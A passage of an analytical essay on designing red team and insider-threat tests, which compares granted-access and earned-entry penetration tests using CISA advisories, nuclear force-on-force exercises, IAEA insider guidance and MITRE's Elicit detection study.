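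Stages can depend on one another within a single company too. Testers who get in through an employee's mailbox may learn from the messages where the important files are, but they may also alarm someone, which makes the later stages harder. It is hard to tell in advance whether skipping the entry makes the rest of a particular test easier or harder.

### What three failed tests prove

If a company runs three tests from the inside and none reaches the flag, that is weak evidence that its internal defences are good. If *p* is the chance that one test succeeds, and the tests are independent and alike, the chance that all three fail is (1 − *p*)³. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 63%, so by the usual 95% standard, three failures are compatible with any chance of success up to that level. Even if each test had a 50% chance of success, all three would fail in one case out of eight.

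Doctors have the same problem when a complication has not yet occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that they can estimate the upper limit of the risk by dividing three by the number of patients. This works for more than 30 patients, but for three tests it gives an unhelpful upper limit of 100%. So few cases require the exact binomial distribution, as above, which *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* recommends whenever the number of events is zero or very small.

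Bringing the upper limit below 10% would take 29 failures in a row. A bank tested under DORA every three years, with three scenarios each time, would need ten tests to reach 29, and the first and last would be 27 years apart. By then the bank would have replaced most of the systems that the early tests examined.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the attack scenarios to be independent of one another, but this planning rule can't make their outcomes statistically independent. The same team attacks the same bank in the same few months, so if the testers are unfamiliar with one of the bank's systems, this can make every scenario that involves it fail. In the extreme case, all three scenarios always succeed or fail together, so they count as one test and the upper limit is 95%.

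A success is much more informative because it proves that a path to the flag existed, even if every other test fails. It still shows little about how often an attacker would succeed. On the same assumptions, three successes in three tests are compatible with any chance of success above about 37%.

### Three policies for granting entry

Some organisations may reasonably prefer that testers gain every entry themselves. A team that starts with no access and reaches the payroll database has shown that a complete attack works against defenders who had a chance to notice each step. Nobody has to ask whether the foothold was realistic or which alarms were missing. If the planned time is too short, the organisation can run a longer test. CISA (2024) starts its SILENTSHIELD assessments with a no-notice, long-term simulation of a state attacker. In the invented time budget, extending the test from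 12 weeks to 26 would leave testers at least six weeks inside in 96% of cases.

But 14 more weeks of testing are expensive, and a long test can still run out of time. CISA (2023) describes a team that had a viable plan for compromising a second sensitive system but could not complete it within the assessment period. A failure to get in is also hard to interpret. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) cites interviews by Happe and Cito in which professional testers said they never search for unknown vulnerabilities when attacking company networks because they have too little time. An attacker with more time might. Testers who start inside face the same limit, so a granted start does not fully make up for the lack of time.

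Assumed-breach tests grant entry from the start on the assumption that a determined attacker will get in eventually, so they can concentrate on what the attacker does next (*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, 2025). The formula shows that this reasoning works when the chance of entry is close to 100%. The overall risk is then almost the same as the chance of success after entry, and the test measures nearly everything that matters, apart from the distortions. This is true for an attacker with a 15% chance of getting in each week for six months. It is not true for one with a 1% weekly chance, because the outer defences would usually keep that attacker out, allowing entry only about 23% of the time over the same period.

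Starting the testers inside also lets a company use twelve weeks for two six-week tests from different positions, perhaps a clerk's laptop and a developer's account. It can also repeat a test from the same position after changing its defences. If the testers got in by a different route each time, the company could not easily tell whether a better result came from the changes or from a worse foothold. If the threat is an employee who already has access, time spent attacking the outer defences would not test that threat, because the employee does not need to break in.

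Granting entry only after a fair attempt to break in is meant to keep some of each benefit. In the invented budget, every test has enough time, and 39% of the teams still break in on their own. Failed attempts also give the blue team something to detect, so only some of the early alarms are missing. mnemonic required at least two weeks of failed attempts before it received the web shell described earlier. At a 15% weekly chance of breaking in, about 28% of teams would succeed within two weeks.

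The weakness of this policy is that a short attempt reveals little about the outer defences. Testers with a 5% chance of getting in each week would still fail in 86% of three-week attempts. The failure rate would be 61% if the weekly chance were 15%, and 34% if it were 30%. Three weeks without success are therefore only weak evidence that the company is hard to enter. Testers who know that a login will arrive on a set date may also try less hard to get in. The ECB asks them to plan several options for each phase in case the first fails, so the control team can check how many they tried. If they tried only one by the deadline, the attempt was probably not fair.

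If an organisation wants to learn about intruders in general and can run only one long test, the best default seems to be giving the testers a fair chance to break in, then helping them get inside if they fail. The attempt takes a few weeks, and the help prevents the worst result, in which the testers spend the whole test outside. Starting inside makes more sense if the organisation tests its outer defences separately or has a specific question about the later stages of an attack.

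### Is a granted start cheating?

mnemonic expects some people to call its web shell cheating, and answers that the purpose of a TIBER test is learning. This is a good reason for running the test that way, but it leaves open what the organisation can honestly say about the result.

It is fair to criticize an assumed-breach test if someone presents its result as a complete attack. For example, "The red team reached the payment system" is misleading if the control team supplied the login. The blue team can also reasonably complain if it kept the testers out for a month and the headline mentions only the captured flag, so the report should explain why the testers needed help.

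The claims that a result supports depend on how the testers got in and how far they went.

| What happened | What the result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Testers earned their entry and reached the flag | An attacker with similar skill and time could do the same | This is the likeliest route, or the only one |
| Testers never got in | This team found no way in during the test | A more patient attacker would fail, or the internal defences work |
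| Testers had a granted start and reached the flag | An attacker who held this position could reach the flag | An attacker is likely to gain this position |
| Testers had a granted start and missed the flag | This team could not reach the flag from this position in time | The flag is safe from other positions, or from trusted staff |
| Testers failed to get in, received help and reached the flag | The outer defences held for a stated time, and the flag was reachable from the granted position | The testers carried out the whole attack |

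The accompanying text can be short. *Cochise* states plainly that its program does not cover initial access, such as through phishing, remote exploitation or physical access. A bank could write: "The testers tried for three weeks to get in and failed. The control team then gave them an ordinary user's login, and five weeks later they reached the payment system without the defenders noticing." A director can see from this that the money should probably go on internal defences first, and can ask how easily a criminal could obtain such a login.

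The test cannot answer that question, but the bank can separately estimate how hard it would be for an attacker to get the position it granted. Durán and colleagues propose rating attacks by difficulty because they consider the probability of an attack too uncertain to guide spending. Their scale has five levels, from what the general population could easily manage to what normally takes elite forces or the support of a state, and they rate both the preparation for an attack and its execution. The bank could rate the position it granted on a similar scale. The captured flag is urgent if an ordinary criminal could obtain the login, but if only a state could, the bank may have easier attacks to deal with first.

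## What published red team reports show

CISA tests the defences of federal bodies and infrastructure operators, and occasionally publishes a detailed advisory about a test. Four of these advisories, from 2023 to 2026, cover five organisations. In each test, the red team first tried to break in on its own. In one, the defenders shut the team out and the control team then gave it a new starting point inside, so readers can compare what the test found before and after that point.

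Testers often measure their progress by whether they control the domain, which is the set of accounts, computers and permissions that a large organisation usually manages through one central directory. Whoever controls the directory can log in to nearly any machine in the domain as nearly any user.

### The same attack on two organisations

CISA published advisory AA26-237A, "A Tale of Two SOCs", on 25 August 2026. A SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), CISA tested two organisations at the same time with similar methods. Organisation A is in the government services sector, and Organisation B is a water and wastewater utility.

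At A, the testers found a web application with default passwords still set on several built-in accounts. This let them send phishing emails from an internal address, which gained them four workstations. Two misconfigured domain settings then let them gain higher privileges. They reached three of what CISA calls sensitive business systems using passwords and cloud keys that A had stored in plain text. Some of the keys never expired. In the cloud, they used applications with excessive permissions to read the security team's email and check whether anyone had noticed them.

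Organization A's defenders learnt of the breach only when CISA told them, according to SC Media. Their software had raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms from ordinary business buried them, many with higher severity ratings. The organization also had several security operations centres that could not see each other's information, and its analysts had little authority to act. In one case they dismissed a genuine alert about a management server because they could not find out who owned the server.

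At B, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The SOC saw each program as it ran and disconnected the affected workstations from the network after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, though accounts differ on the order. The testers lost their connections before they could spread to other machines.

The control team then ran the testers' program on an ordinary machine it had chosen. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) quotes CISA's explanation that this machine "replicated the level of access the red team would have had" without the detection. From there, the testers found the readable password of a service account, an account that programs use. The account had rights over the server that runs the directory, and the testers used it to take over the whole domain. They also reached sensitive business systems, cloud resources and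 a bastion host, a guarded gateway, in the buffer zone between the office network and the network that controls the physical equipment.

B, the water utility, passed the first part of the test but then lost control of its network to testers who started from one ordinary machine. Someone who reads only the headlines could easily get the wrong idea of this result. Starks writes that the testers' later attempts were foiled, but the passage he quotes from CISA describes them moving through B's systems. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA's summary that the team achieved full domain compromise in both environments.

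### What an early finish would have hidden

If CISA had stopped when B's analysts isolated the third workstation, its report on the utility would have been short and favourable. It would have left out most of what the utility needed to fix:

- The service account's password was in a readable configuration file, and it opened the way to the whole domain.
- The connection between the in-house and cloud systems let the testers reach every employee's email, and some accounts lacked a second login check, as WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) explains. WaterISAC is an information-sharing body for the water sector.
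- B did not use Conditional Access, a Microsoft tool that restricts logins, for the accounts that programs use.
- It had no process for cancelling stolen login tokens, which let an attacker stay logged in without a password.
- An intruder on the office network could reach the gateway to the control network.

Ending the test early would also have hidden defenses that worked. The gateway blocked outgoing internet connections, so the testers could not control it remotely, and the defenders noticed them there and isolated the machine. The testers never entered the control systems, which may be the most important result of the test for a water utility. CISA obtained this result only because the control team let the testers back in.

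Starting from the access they were given, the testers took over the domain and reached business systems and cloud resources before they got to the gateway. In the passage Starks quotes, the only detection CISA mentions after the restart is the one at the gateway. B's analysts were evidently very good at spotting a malicious program on an office computer, but they seem to have been much worse at spotting someone using a valid password.

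An overt penetration test or a review of configuration files would probably have found the utility's readable password sooner and for less money, but might have listed it among dozens of other faults. The covert test showed that this password gave access from an ordinary machine to the whole network, and that the testers could get as far as the gateway to the control systems.

Another objection is that B had already stopped the attack, so everything after the restart was hypothetical. B did catch all three malicious programs, but three is a small sample. By the 95% standard used earlier, that result is compatible with any chance of catching a malicious program above about 37%. Even a SOC with a 90% chance of catching each program independently would have a 65% chance of missing at least one out of ten. A real attacker would probably do worse against B, because a few infections in one morning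 would put most analysts on alert and make further catches more likely. The utility would still be unwise to plan on its analysts never missing one.

### Was the restart at the utility realistic?

CISA used a version of the accomplice clicker after staff had clicked. Norges Bank's guidance excludes this because the defences that stopped the program the first time would normally stop it again. At B, however, the programs ran, and the analysts cut the machines off minutes later. A volunteer's click could therefore get the red team further if the analysts missed the next alert or had a reason to leave the machine alone.

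The guidance doesn't apply to American tests, and its alternative, an ordinary user's account, would have raised a similar problem. CISA wanted to put the testers where they would have been if the defenders had missed them. A SOC that misses a malicious program on a workstation is probably weaker than B's, so it would probably miss more of what came later. B's analysts had also just dealt with three infections and may have been watching more closely than usual. For both reasons, B's defence after the restart probably looked better than it would have if an intruder had slipped past.

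The testers took the domain although the defenders were capable and possibly on alert, so it is reasonable to conclude that an intruder who had slipped past them could have taken it too. The detection at the gateway is weaker evidence, because a SOC that missed the intruder's entry might have missed the activity there as well. The block on the internet connection would have worked whether or not the SOC noticed the intruder.

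### Where the testers landed

An earlier advisory, AA24-193A, shows how much the starting point can matter within a single organisation. In 2023, a CISA red team spent about eight months testing a federal civilian agency, working openly with its defenders for the last three. According to Security Boulevard (2024), the testers first got in through an unpatched web server in a part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system used mainly on servers. They could not reach the Windows network from there, but they got into it separately by phishing and took over the entire domain. CISA (2024) reports that they then moved into a partner organisation and that nobody detected them during the first phase.

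If the agency had instead commissioned an assumed-breach test that gave testers access at only one starting point, testers who started on the Solaris server might have reported that an intruder could not reach the Windows network, while testers who started on an office computer would have reported that an intruder could take over everything. Both reports would have been accurate, but if the agency had received only the first, it might have felt much safer than it was.

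The 2023 team could use both routes because it had about five months before the open phase began. In a 12-week test with several scenarios, a team stuck on the Solaris server would have had good reason to ask for a leg-up. An ordinary Windows login would have given it roughly the same access as the phishing did, and the report could have recorded that this team was unable to get further from the Solaris server.

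The testers in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* also started on a machine they had not planned to, a Linux web server instead of an employee's computer. They had emailed 13 employees, one of whom ran two of their malicious programs, but a technical control unknown to the testers kept them out. They then got onto the server through the leftover web shell. According to CISA, they could read a shared folder with the personal files of hundreds of Linux users once they had raised their permissions. The folder contained 61 private login keys, including keys for two accounts with full control over hundreds of servers, and a file with a readable domain password.

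The testers moved to several Linux servers within a week and compromised the directory server after about two weeks. If the organisation had given them a clerk's laptop, they would have started on the route that its defences had just blocked. They might eventually have found the shared folder, or they might have spent the test on weaknesses in the Windows systems and never taken the Linux keys. The organisation could also have let them start on the web server, but only if someone there had seen it as a likely way in. Its defenders had reported the server's vulnerability, but its leadership had given the repair a low priority.

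CISA says in the same advisory that gaining access to the directory is not unusual in most of its red team tests, and that it rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor the directory quickly and effectively. If most tests end with control of the domain, that result is of little use for comparing organisations. Organisations A and B both lost their domains, but their defenders performed very differently.

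A test that starts inside therefore needs a target that is harder to reach than control of the domain. In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the testers gained full control of six sensitive business systems through a single management server, but they did not find a path to the internal network where the operational devices were. In one attempt, they took over computers that administrators used for sensitive networks, hoping that someone would unwittingly connect one of these machines to such a network. After several weeks, they lost access to the machines without having reached a new network. A real attacker could have waited longer, so it remains uncertain how well separated those networks were.

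### What happens when defenders catch the testers

Testers sometimes have to help the defenders. The team in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* considered the web shell and the unpatched flaw so dangerous that it officially notified the organisation of both. This was surely right, because a criminal could have got in the same way, but it also showed the defenders where to look. They took the affected website off the public internet, though not the server itself, and a week later they declared an incident.

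The defenders then spent several weeks cutting off the testers' access, until the testers controlled only four machines. This delayed the attack considerably and kept the testers out of many of the sensitive systems. The defenders began their search after being told about the intruder, so their response is good evidence of how the organisation handles a reported intruder but poor evidence of whether it would have discovered one unaided.

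Starting with granted access would have avoided this problem, because testers who are given a laptop by the control team do not need to use a real hole in the outer defences to get in. They can still find an urgent flaw later, and would then have the same duty to report it.

The control team eventually agreed with the testers that the defenders should stop blocking the testers' activity and only report what they saw of it. The water utility's control team dealt with a similar difficulty by giving the testers a new machine and leaving the defenders free to act. In another incident in the earlier test, the defenders had discovered the testers on the server that controlled many others, and the control team told them that this access belonged to the red team. CISA points out that in a real attack the organisation would have had to shut that server down, which would have significantly affected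 its business.

| What the control team did | What the test could still measure | What it could no longer measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the testers a new machine | Detection and response from that point on | Whether an intruder would have got that far |
| Told the defenders that an intruder was the red team | Whether they had noticed the intruder | How well they would have removed it, and at what cost |
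| Told the defenders to watch and report only | What they noticed | Whether they could have stopped the attack |

Giving the testers a new machine preserves the most of the original test, because the defenders can still respond unexpectedly, as B's did at the gateway. It also takes the most time, because the testers may be caught again and need another machine. Standing the defenders down guarantees that the testers can finish. An organisation whose defenders have already spent several weeks removing intruders may reasonably decide that it has learnt enough about their response and want to know what else the testers can reach.

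The advisory also describes help that the testers received after breaking in unaided. The control team told them which ranges of network addresses contained the sensitive systems and later, at their request, which ones to attack next. Under the Norwegian rules this would count as information, the mildest kind of leg-up. An assumed-breach test also includes help, but at a different stage.

### Quiet testers and loud testers

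If nobody notices a red team, either the testers were very stealthy or the defenders were not paying attention. CISA plans its tests in two phases partly to tell these explanations apart. The testers first try to stay hidden, then try to provoke a response.

In its 2023 advisory, AA23-059A, CISA describes the tested organisation as a large operator of critical infrastructure with a mature approach to security. The testers got in by phishing and moved between several sites that were far apart. The organisation never detected them, even in the second phase, when they tried to trigger a security response. This failure made it much less plausible that they had gone undetected in the first phase only because they were exceptionally skilled.

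Its login prompts, which required a second proof of identity, did keep the testers out of one sensitive business system, although nobody had noticed the intrusion. A company that looked only at detection would have missed this success, just as one that looked only at captured flags would have missed the speed of B's analysts.

At the federal agency, the testers also changed their tools to attract the defenders' attention after going unnoticed for months. Testers who start inside can do the same. A company with little time could grant a foothold, let the testers work quietly for a few weeks, and then have them make more and more noise until somebody reacts. The company can compare the level of noise that drew a reaction with the result of its next test, provided that the testers use the same steps both times.

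Noise alone does not explain why nobody reacts to alerts. At Organisation A, the testers were reading the security team's email and saw low- and medium-severity alerts arrive without anyone responding. A's software had therefore done at least part of its job, and buying more of it would probably have added to an already large number of alerts. Interviewing the defenders at the end of the test might also have revealed this, though an analyst may not remember an alert he dismissed in a few seconds months earlier.

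The defenders in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* found the testers on the important management server by noticing unusual use of a login key. The key was genuine, so there was no malicious file to recognise, but the testers used it to log in to several machines at times and for durations that did not match its normal pattern. This kind of monitoring can also catch a disloyal employee, but only one whose behaviour is unusual.

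Commentators give similar explanations for B's success. WaterISAC says the utility's advantage came from knowing what normal activity looks like and letting its defenders act fast, not from a bigger budget. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* quotes Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig, who says the gap between the two organisations "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". That goes too far, because A used several endpoint tools (programs that monitor individual computers) with no shared view between them. This is partly a problem with tools, even if better management could have solved it. Trout, a vendor whose account is less flattering to B, lists the controls that worked there as alerting, blocking outgoing traffic and isolating machines, two of which are largely matters of configuration.

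### Few organisations, and most of them volunteers

Four of the organisations operated critical infrastructure or provided government services, and one was a federal agency. Both organisations in the 2026 advisory asked CISA for the test, as did the one in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. An organisation that requests a red team may take security more seriously than others, or it may have had a security scare. An organisation that suspects its network is badly run has a good reason to avoid the test.

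CISA also decides which tests to write about. It published both of the 2024 advisories in coordination with the organisations it had tested (CISA, 2024; CISA, 2024). Starks calls such reports rare. Advisories are meant to teach other defenders, so a test that exposed an instructive failure is a better candidate than one in which the testers failed at the first attempt. "A Tale of Two SOCs" contrasts two SOCs, which makes a good lesson. The organisations in these advisories may therefore be unusual even among those that CISA has tested.

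Five cases are too few for useful percentages. Only one of the five organisations, the water utility, caught the testers' entry without a tip-off. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of organisations that would do so would run from less than 1% to about 72%. CISA's remark about how often it reaches the directory is based on more tests, but CISA gives no figure.

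The advisories also cannot isolate the effect of the starting point. A and B differed in sector, staff, tools and organisation. The attacks also differed, since the emails at A came from an internal address, which employees are more likely to trust. At B, the granted start came after the earned one, so the defenders had already had some practice. A fairer comparison would randomly assign different starts to similar organisations, or test the same organisation with both starts in random order. This would be expensive, and few organisations would volunteer to have their network taken over twice.

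Counts from regulated tests, such as those under CBEST and TIBER, would be an easier improvement. They would help most if they recorded where the testers started or resumed and whether the testers received help. The federal agency's result would look quite different in a table that listed the Solaris server as the foothold than in one that listed the Windows workstation.

The advisories are strongest as evidence of what can happen. For example, a water utility can catch three intrusions within 20 minutes each and still have an exposed password that gives access to its whole network. CISA could show this because it continued testing after the defenders had caught the intrusions. The advisories provide much less evidence about disloyal employees, because CISA's testers acted as outsiders, and the people who helped them from inside were members of the control team, who had permission to help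 and nothing to hide from their colleagues.

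## How nuclear security exercises represent an insider

CISA's testers never played a disloyal employee, but US regulations require nuclear power plants to be able to fight off armed attackers who have help from an insider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks this with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. The public documents describe in some detail how the exercises simulate the attackers, but contain much less about how they simulate the insider.

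### The attacker a site must be able to defeat

Regulators call this attacker the design basis threat. The NRC defines it as a general description of the adversaries that a site must defend against "with high assurance", and has had one in its regulations since 1979. The current version, in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the federal regulations (*Purpose and scope*), describes one threat of sabotage and another of theft of the most sensitive nuclear material.

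In both cases, the attackers are well trained and willing to die, and they know enough to identify the equipment or locations they need. They also have "knowledgeable inside assistance", which can be passive, active or both. The rule gives "provide information" as an example of passive help, and "facilitate entrance and exit, disable alarms and communications, participate in violent attack" as examples of active help.

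The rule therefore describes an insider as someone who assists an assault from outside. It also lists "an internal threat" as a separate item, with no outside attackers, but does not describe it further. The public text specifies what weapons the outsiders carry, but not whether the lone insider is a guard, an engineer or a cleaner, or how long this person has to act.

### What the mock attackers receive

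The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to hold force-on-force exercises at each power plant at least once every three years. A mock force tries to reach a "target set", a group of safety components, and simulate damaging it. The attackers and guards use blank-firing weapons fitted with laser equipment that registers hits. A separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

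The NRC described the preparations for a mock attack in a 2026 staff paper. In the first week, inspectors tour the site, study the plant's written defence strategy and try out attacks in table-top drills. They then write scenarios and give them to the mock attackers, who plan and rehearse a detailed mission. The plant can object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat. The attack takes place about two weeks later. The guards fail if the attackers simulate destroying or compromising every component of the target set.

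According to NRC (2013), the mock attackers are contractors whom the nuclear industry hires to work to the NRC's specifications. They base their plan on the plant's own defence documents and have time to rehearse it before they attack. These documents probably give them more information than most passive insiders could. The exercise therefore does little to test how hard it would be to find an informant, but it is a demanding test of whether the guards could cope with attackers who had found one.

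Information about the mock attack can also leak to the guards. The plant receives the approved mission in advance because its staff have to prepare the controllers who manage the exercise. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, observed three inspections for its 2006 report *Nuclear Power Plants*. The report warns that a lapse in protecting one planned scenario may have helped the guards perform better.

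### Whether anyone plays the active insider

Public documents do not make clear whether anyone plays an insider in nuclear security exercises. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes a mock force that attacks from outside the plant. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes "commando-style attacks" and does not mention a helper on the staff. Neither account rules out an insider, since the NRC treats the details of the inspections as Safeguards Information, which the Atomic Energy Act protects from disclosure.

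An exercise could represent an insider without using an actor. At an agreed moment, the controllers could announce that a certain door is open or a certain alarm is not working, and the guards would have to respond. This would show how the open door or failed alarm affects the defence. But like the planted device in a bank's test, it would skip the employee's walk to the door, when a colleague might ask what he is doing there.

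The US Department of Energy runs its own exercises at government nuclear sites and prepares its scenarios differently. A team at each site writes a catalogue of scenarios, a federal official approves it, and the assessors pick one scenario for the exercise. The NRC's staff paper describes this procedure but doesn't mention what inside help the scenarios include, so its description would fit a catalogue with an insider in every scenario or in none.

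### The IAEA's classes of insider

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives fuller, non-binding guidance in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, revised in 2020, which says that insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. Sometimes one is enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who has little access to the site could still use their authority to issue a false delivery order.

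The IAEA classifies insiders by what they do. The last column of this table adds the closest equivalent in a computer test.

| Insider | What the person does | Closest equivalent in a computer test |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Helps an adversary without knowing it, for example by clicking a malicious link | An accomplice who runs the testers' program |
| Passive | Knowingly provides information and nothing else | Network plans or system details given to the testers |
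| Active, non-violent | Uses stealth or deceit to steal, or to help others by opening doors or ignoring alarms | A planted device, or an employee's account that the testers use as the employee would |
| Active, violent | Does the same, and is willing to use force against staff | None |

The guidance lists coercion as a motive, alongside money, ideology, revenge and ego, so it does not put blackmailed employees in a separate class. This is convenient for testers, who can reproduce a blackmailed employee's actions much more easily than their fear. But it leaves out anything that depends on the fear, such as whether the employee would confess to a manager if the company made that easy.

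The IAEA expects passive insiders and non-violent active insiders to stop if they are likely to be identified, though the active ones might still be willing to risk detection. If a storeroom alarm shows that someone opened a cabinet at night, but twelve people have the key, the site has detected the theft without identifying the thief, who may be willing to try again. An alert about a network account that six administrators share has the same weakness. A test of insider defences should therefore record whether the defenders identified the insider, as well as whether they noticed anything.

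### When the guard may be the thief

In its guidance, the IAEA tells sites to write response procedures on the assumption that someone involved in the response could be the adversary, whereas planners for an outside assault can count every guard as a defender. The insider might report a false emergency to distract colleagues, or use an emergency drill as cover.

To evaluate its defences, a site pairs each target with a kind of insider and lists the actions the insider would need to take and the protective measures they would meet. It then considers how the insider's access, authority and knowledge could defeat each measure. An invented example shows how much this can change the result. Suppose a thief taking material from a storeroom has to get past a colleague in the room, a guard watching a camera and a search at the gate. These measures detect the theft 60%, 50% and 70% of the time, independently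 of one another.

| Who the thief is | Measures that still count | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| A technician | All three | 94% |
| The camera guard | Colleague and gate search | 88% |
| The guard who searches people at the gate | Colleague and camera | 80% |
| The gate guard, with the colleague's help | Camera | 50% |

An analyst who counted all three measures every time would report 94% for the site. The true figures could be lower than those in the table, because a camera guard also knows the camera's blind spots.

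Pairs of insiders are hard to analyse because there are so many. A site with 200 employees has 19,900 possible pairs, and sorting staff into ten roles still leaves 55 combinations. The IAEA acknowledges the difficulty and suggests evaluating measures that make collusion harder, such as dividing access and knowledge so that no small group has everything it needs.

The guidance recommends analysing scenarios largely on paper, with figures from performance tests. For example, a site could have someone carry a harmless test source past the radiation monitor at the gate fifty times and use the detection rate in its analysis. This is cheaper than staging a whole theft and can cover many more kinds of insider. But the final figure depends on the analyst having thought of the right scenario, and it assumes that the measures fail independently of one another.

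### Why assault is easier to test than theft

*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers in force-on-force exercises, and that about 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long advocated stricter nuclear security, but the figures support his view that the exercises find weaknesses. The NRC's staff paper also reports that the exercises reveal problems that inspectors cannot readily see in a plant's security plans.

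None of these figures measures protection against theft by staff. At a power plant, the mock attackers win by simulating the destruction of safety equipment, so an employee who carried something out through the gate would not count as a failure. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn organisations against assuming that background checks will solve the insider problem, or that insiders never conspire with one another. A site could make both mistakes and still pass every force-on-force exercise.

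Others have criticised the design basis threat itself. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told a House subcommittee that the NRC's commissioners had minimised the impact of an active insider because the industry said protecting against one was too expensive. The public rule still includes active help from an insider, so the dispute must be about how much of it a plant has to plan for, which outsiders cannot check.

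Regulators address the insider threat mostly outside the exercises. The NRC has programmes to ensure that staff are trustworthy and reliable, including vetting before access, fitness-for-duty checks such as drug tests, and behavioural observation, in which staff watch for worrying changes in one another. Plants also have insider mitigation programmes, which the NRC says they have extended to people who work with cybersecurity equipment. In June 2026 the NRC issued a draft revision of its guide to these programmes.

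Vetting lowers the chance that a site has a disloyal employee. An exercise that starts with a disloyal employee cannot measure this benefit, just as a test that starts from a clerk's laptop cannot show the benefit of a better email filter. The IAEA acknowledges that such preventive measures are difficult to evaluate quantitatively, and suggests testing whether the procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them. For example, a site might test whether supervisors report the behaviour they are supposed to report. The result would be useful even without an estimate of how many thieves this reporting deters.

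American regulators are now loosening both kinds of protection. NRC (2025) cut the number of exercises per inspection from two to one. In April 2026, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) gave plants a larger role in writing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle, the agency is to stop running its own exercises and observe one that the plant conducts. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes less frequent random drug testing for most employees and would let plants escort some construction workers instead of enrolling them in a fitness-for-duty programme. The NRC says security will remain adequate and the savings will be large.

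Lyman objects that plants that run their own exercises can bias them in their own favour. The insider's part seems especially easy to bias, because a plant that writes the scenario can choose a helper who knows little and opens the least important door. The NRC could prevent this by specifying the helper's role and access itself. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, has said it would accept having the NRC set a scenario's key parameters and the plant fill in the details.

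### From a guarded site to a computer network

Companies can use several of these ideas to test their own networks. They can tell testers where the target is, so that the test includes information an informant would reveal. They can also check whether each defence would still work if the person who runs it were the insider. If the simulated insider is an administrator who can delete logs, the company should not count those logs as a defence unless it keeps a copy that the administrator cannot delete.

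The IAEA's warning about drills also applies to covert tests. In one of CISA's tests, the control team told the defenders that an intruder on an important server was the red team. If a real thief had been using the same server, the defenders might have stopped looking. A control team should confirm each suspicious action against the testers' own records before calling off the defenders.

The mock assault is a poor model for simulated-insider testing. The guards must stop the attackers before they reach the target, and the exercise is over in minutes or hours. The IAEA notes that insiders can spread their actions over a long period and perform them in no predictable order, so an analysis based on a path or a timeline may not fit them. An employee with an account can copy one file in March and another in June, and may never do anything that looks like an attack.

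Theft of nuclear material also reduces the amount on site, so a site can discover it by taking an inventory. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company has to detect the copying or the transfer, because a later inventory would find nothing missing.

Repetition can help the defenders in both settings. If each small theft has an independent 2% chance of being noticed, the chance that at least one of fifty is noticed is about 64%. But if a thief keeps every theft below the level that triggers an alarm, the fiftieth is no more likely to trigger one than the first. If a company has kept its computer logs, analysts can still search a year of them for a slow pattern that was not visible on any single day. Testers could check whether analysts find such a pattern by copying harmless marked files in small amounts over several months, alongside the normal work of the employee whose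 account they use. This would take the testers little time each week, but it would not fit into a 12-week test.

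## Experiments in which people play the insider

Researchers have studied employees who slowly copy files using their own access by asking people to play this role on working networks, and by adding invented thefts to the computer records of real staff. Because the researchers know who the thief is, they can count how often a detector finds the thief and how many honest people it flags. The number of honest people flagged is hard to get from a red team exercise, which focuses on what the testers do.

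### A red team that used its own accounts

In 2002, MITRE began researching employees who misuse legitimate access, according to *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009). The research first produced Elicit, a system for finding people who gather information unrelated to their jobs. In *elicit*, Maloof and Stephens (2007) describe sensors on a large company's internal network that recorded what staff read, searched for and printed, and 76 detectors that each looked for one kind of suspicious behaviour. One detector reported anyone who printed on a different floor from their office, because staff had sent about 95% of their documents to a printer on their own floor. Elicit then combined the alerts into one threat score per person, using probabilities that three experts had supplied.

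To test Elicit, a red team wrote scenarios based on public espionage cases and carried out five of them, running three twice with different players. One player was a system administrator collecting financial reports, and another was a disgruntled employee about to leave. Players were told what to steal, but not how to do it or how long to take. They used their own accounts during normal operation. An intermediary separated the records of the thefts from everything else and inserted one theft at a time into a month of ordinary activity. Elicit's developers knew which month to examine, but not who the thief was or what the thief wanted.

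Elicit flagged the thief on 16 of the 19 days when one was active, or 84%. On an average day it also flagged 23 of 1,548 users who were not part of the test, a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The 19 days came from only six thefts by three players, and Elicit flagged the thief at least once in five of the six thefts. By the 95% standard used earlier, five out of six is compatible with any detection rate from about 36% to more than 99%.

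Maloof and Stephens left out two further thefts because a wrong setting had sent the players' traffic around the sensors. This was reasonable for judging the detectors, but a company judging its whole defence would count both as misses, making the result five thefts detected out of eight. Elicit never flagged one thief, who took software from an internal store; the developers had built their detectors around documents.

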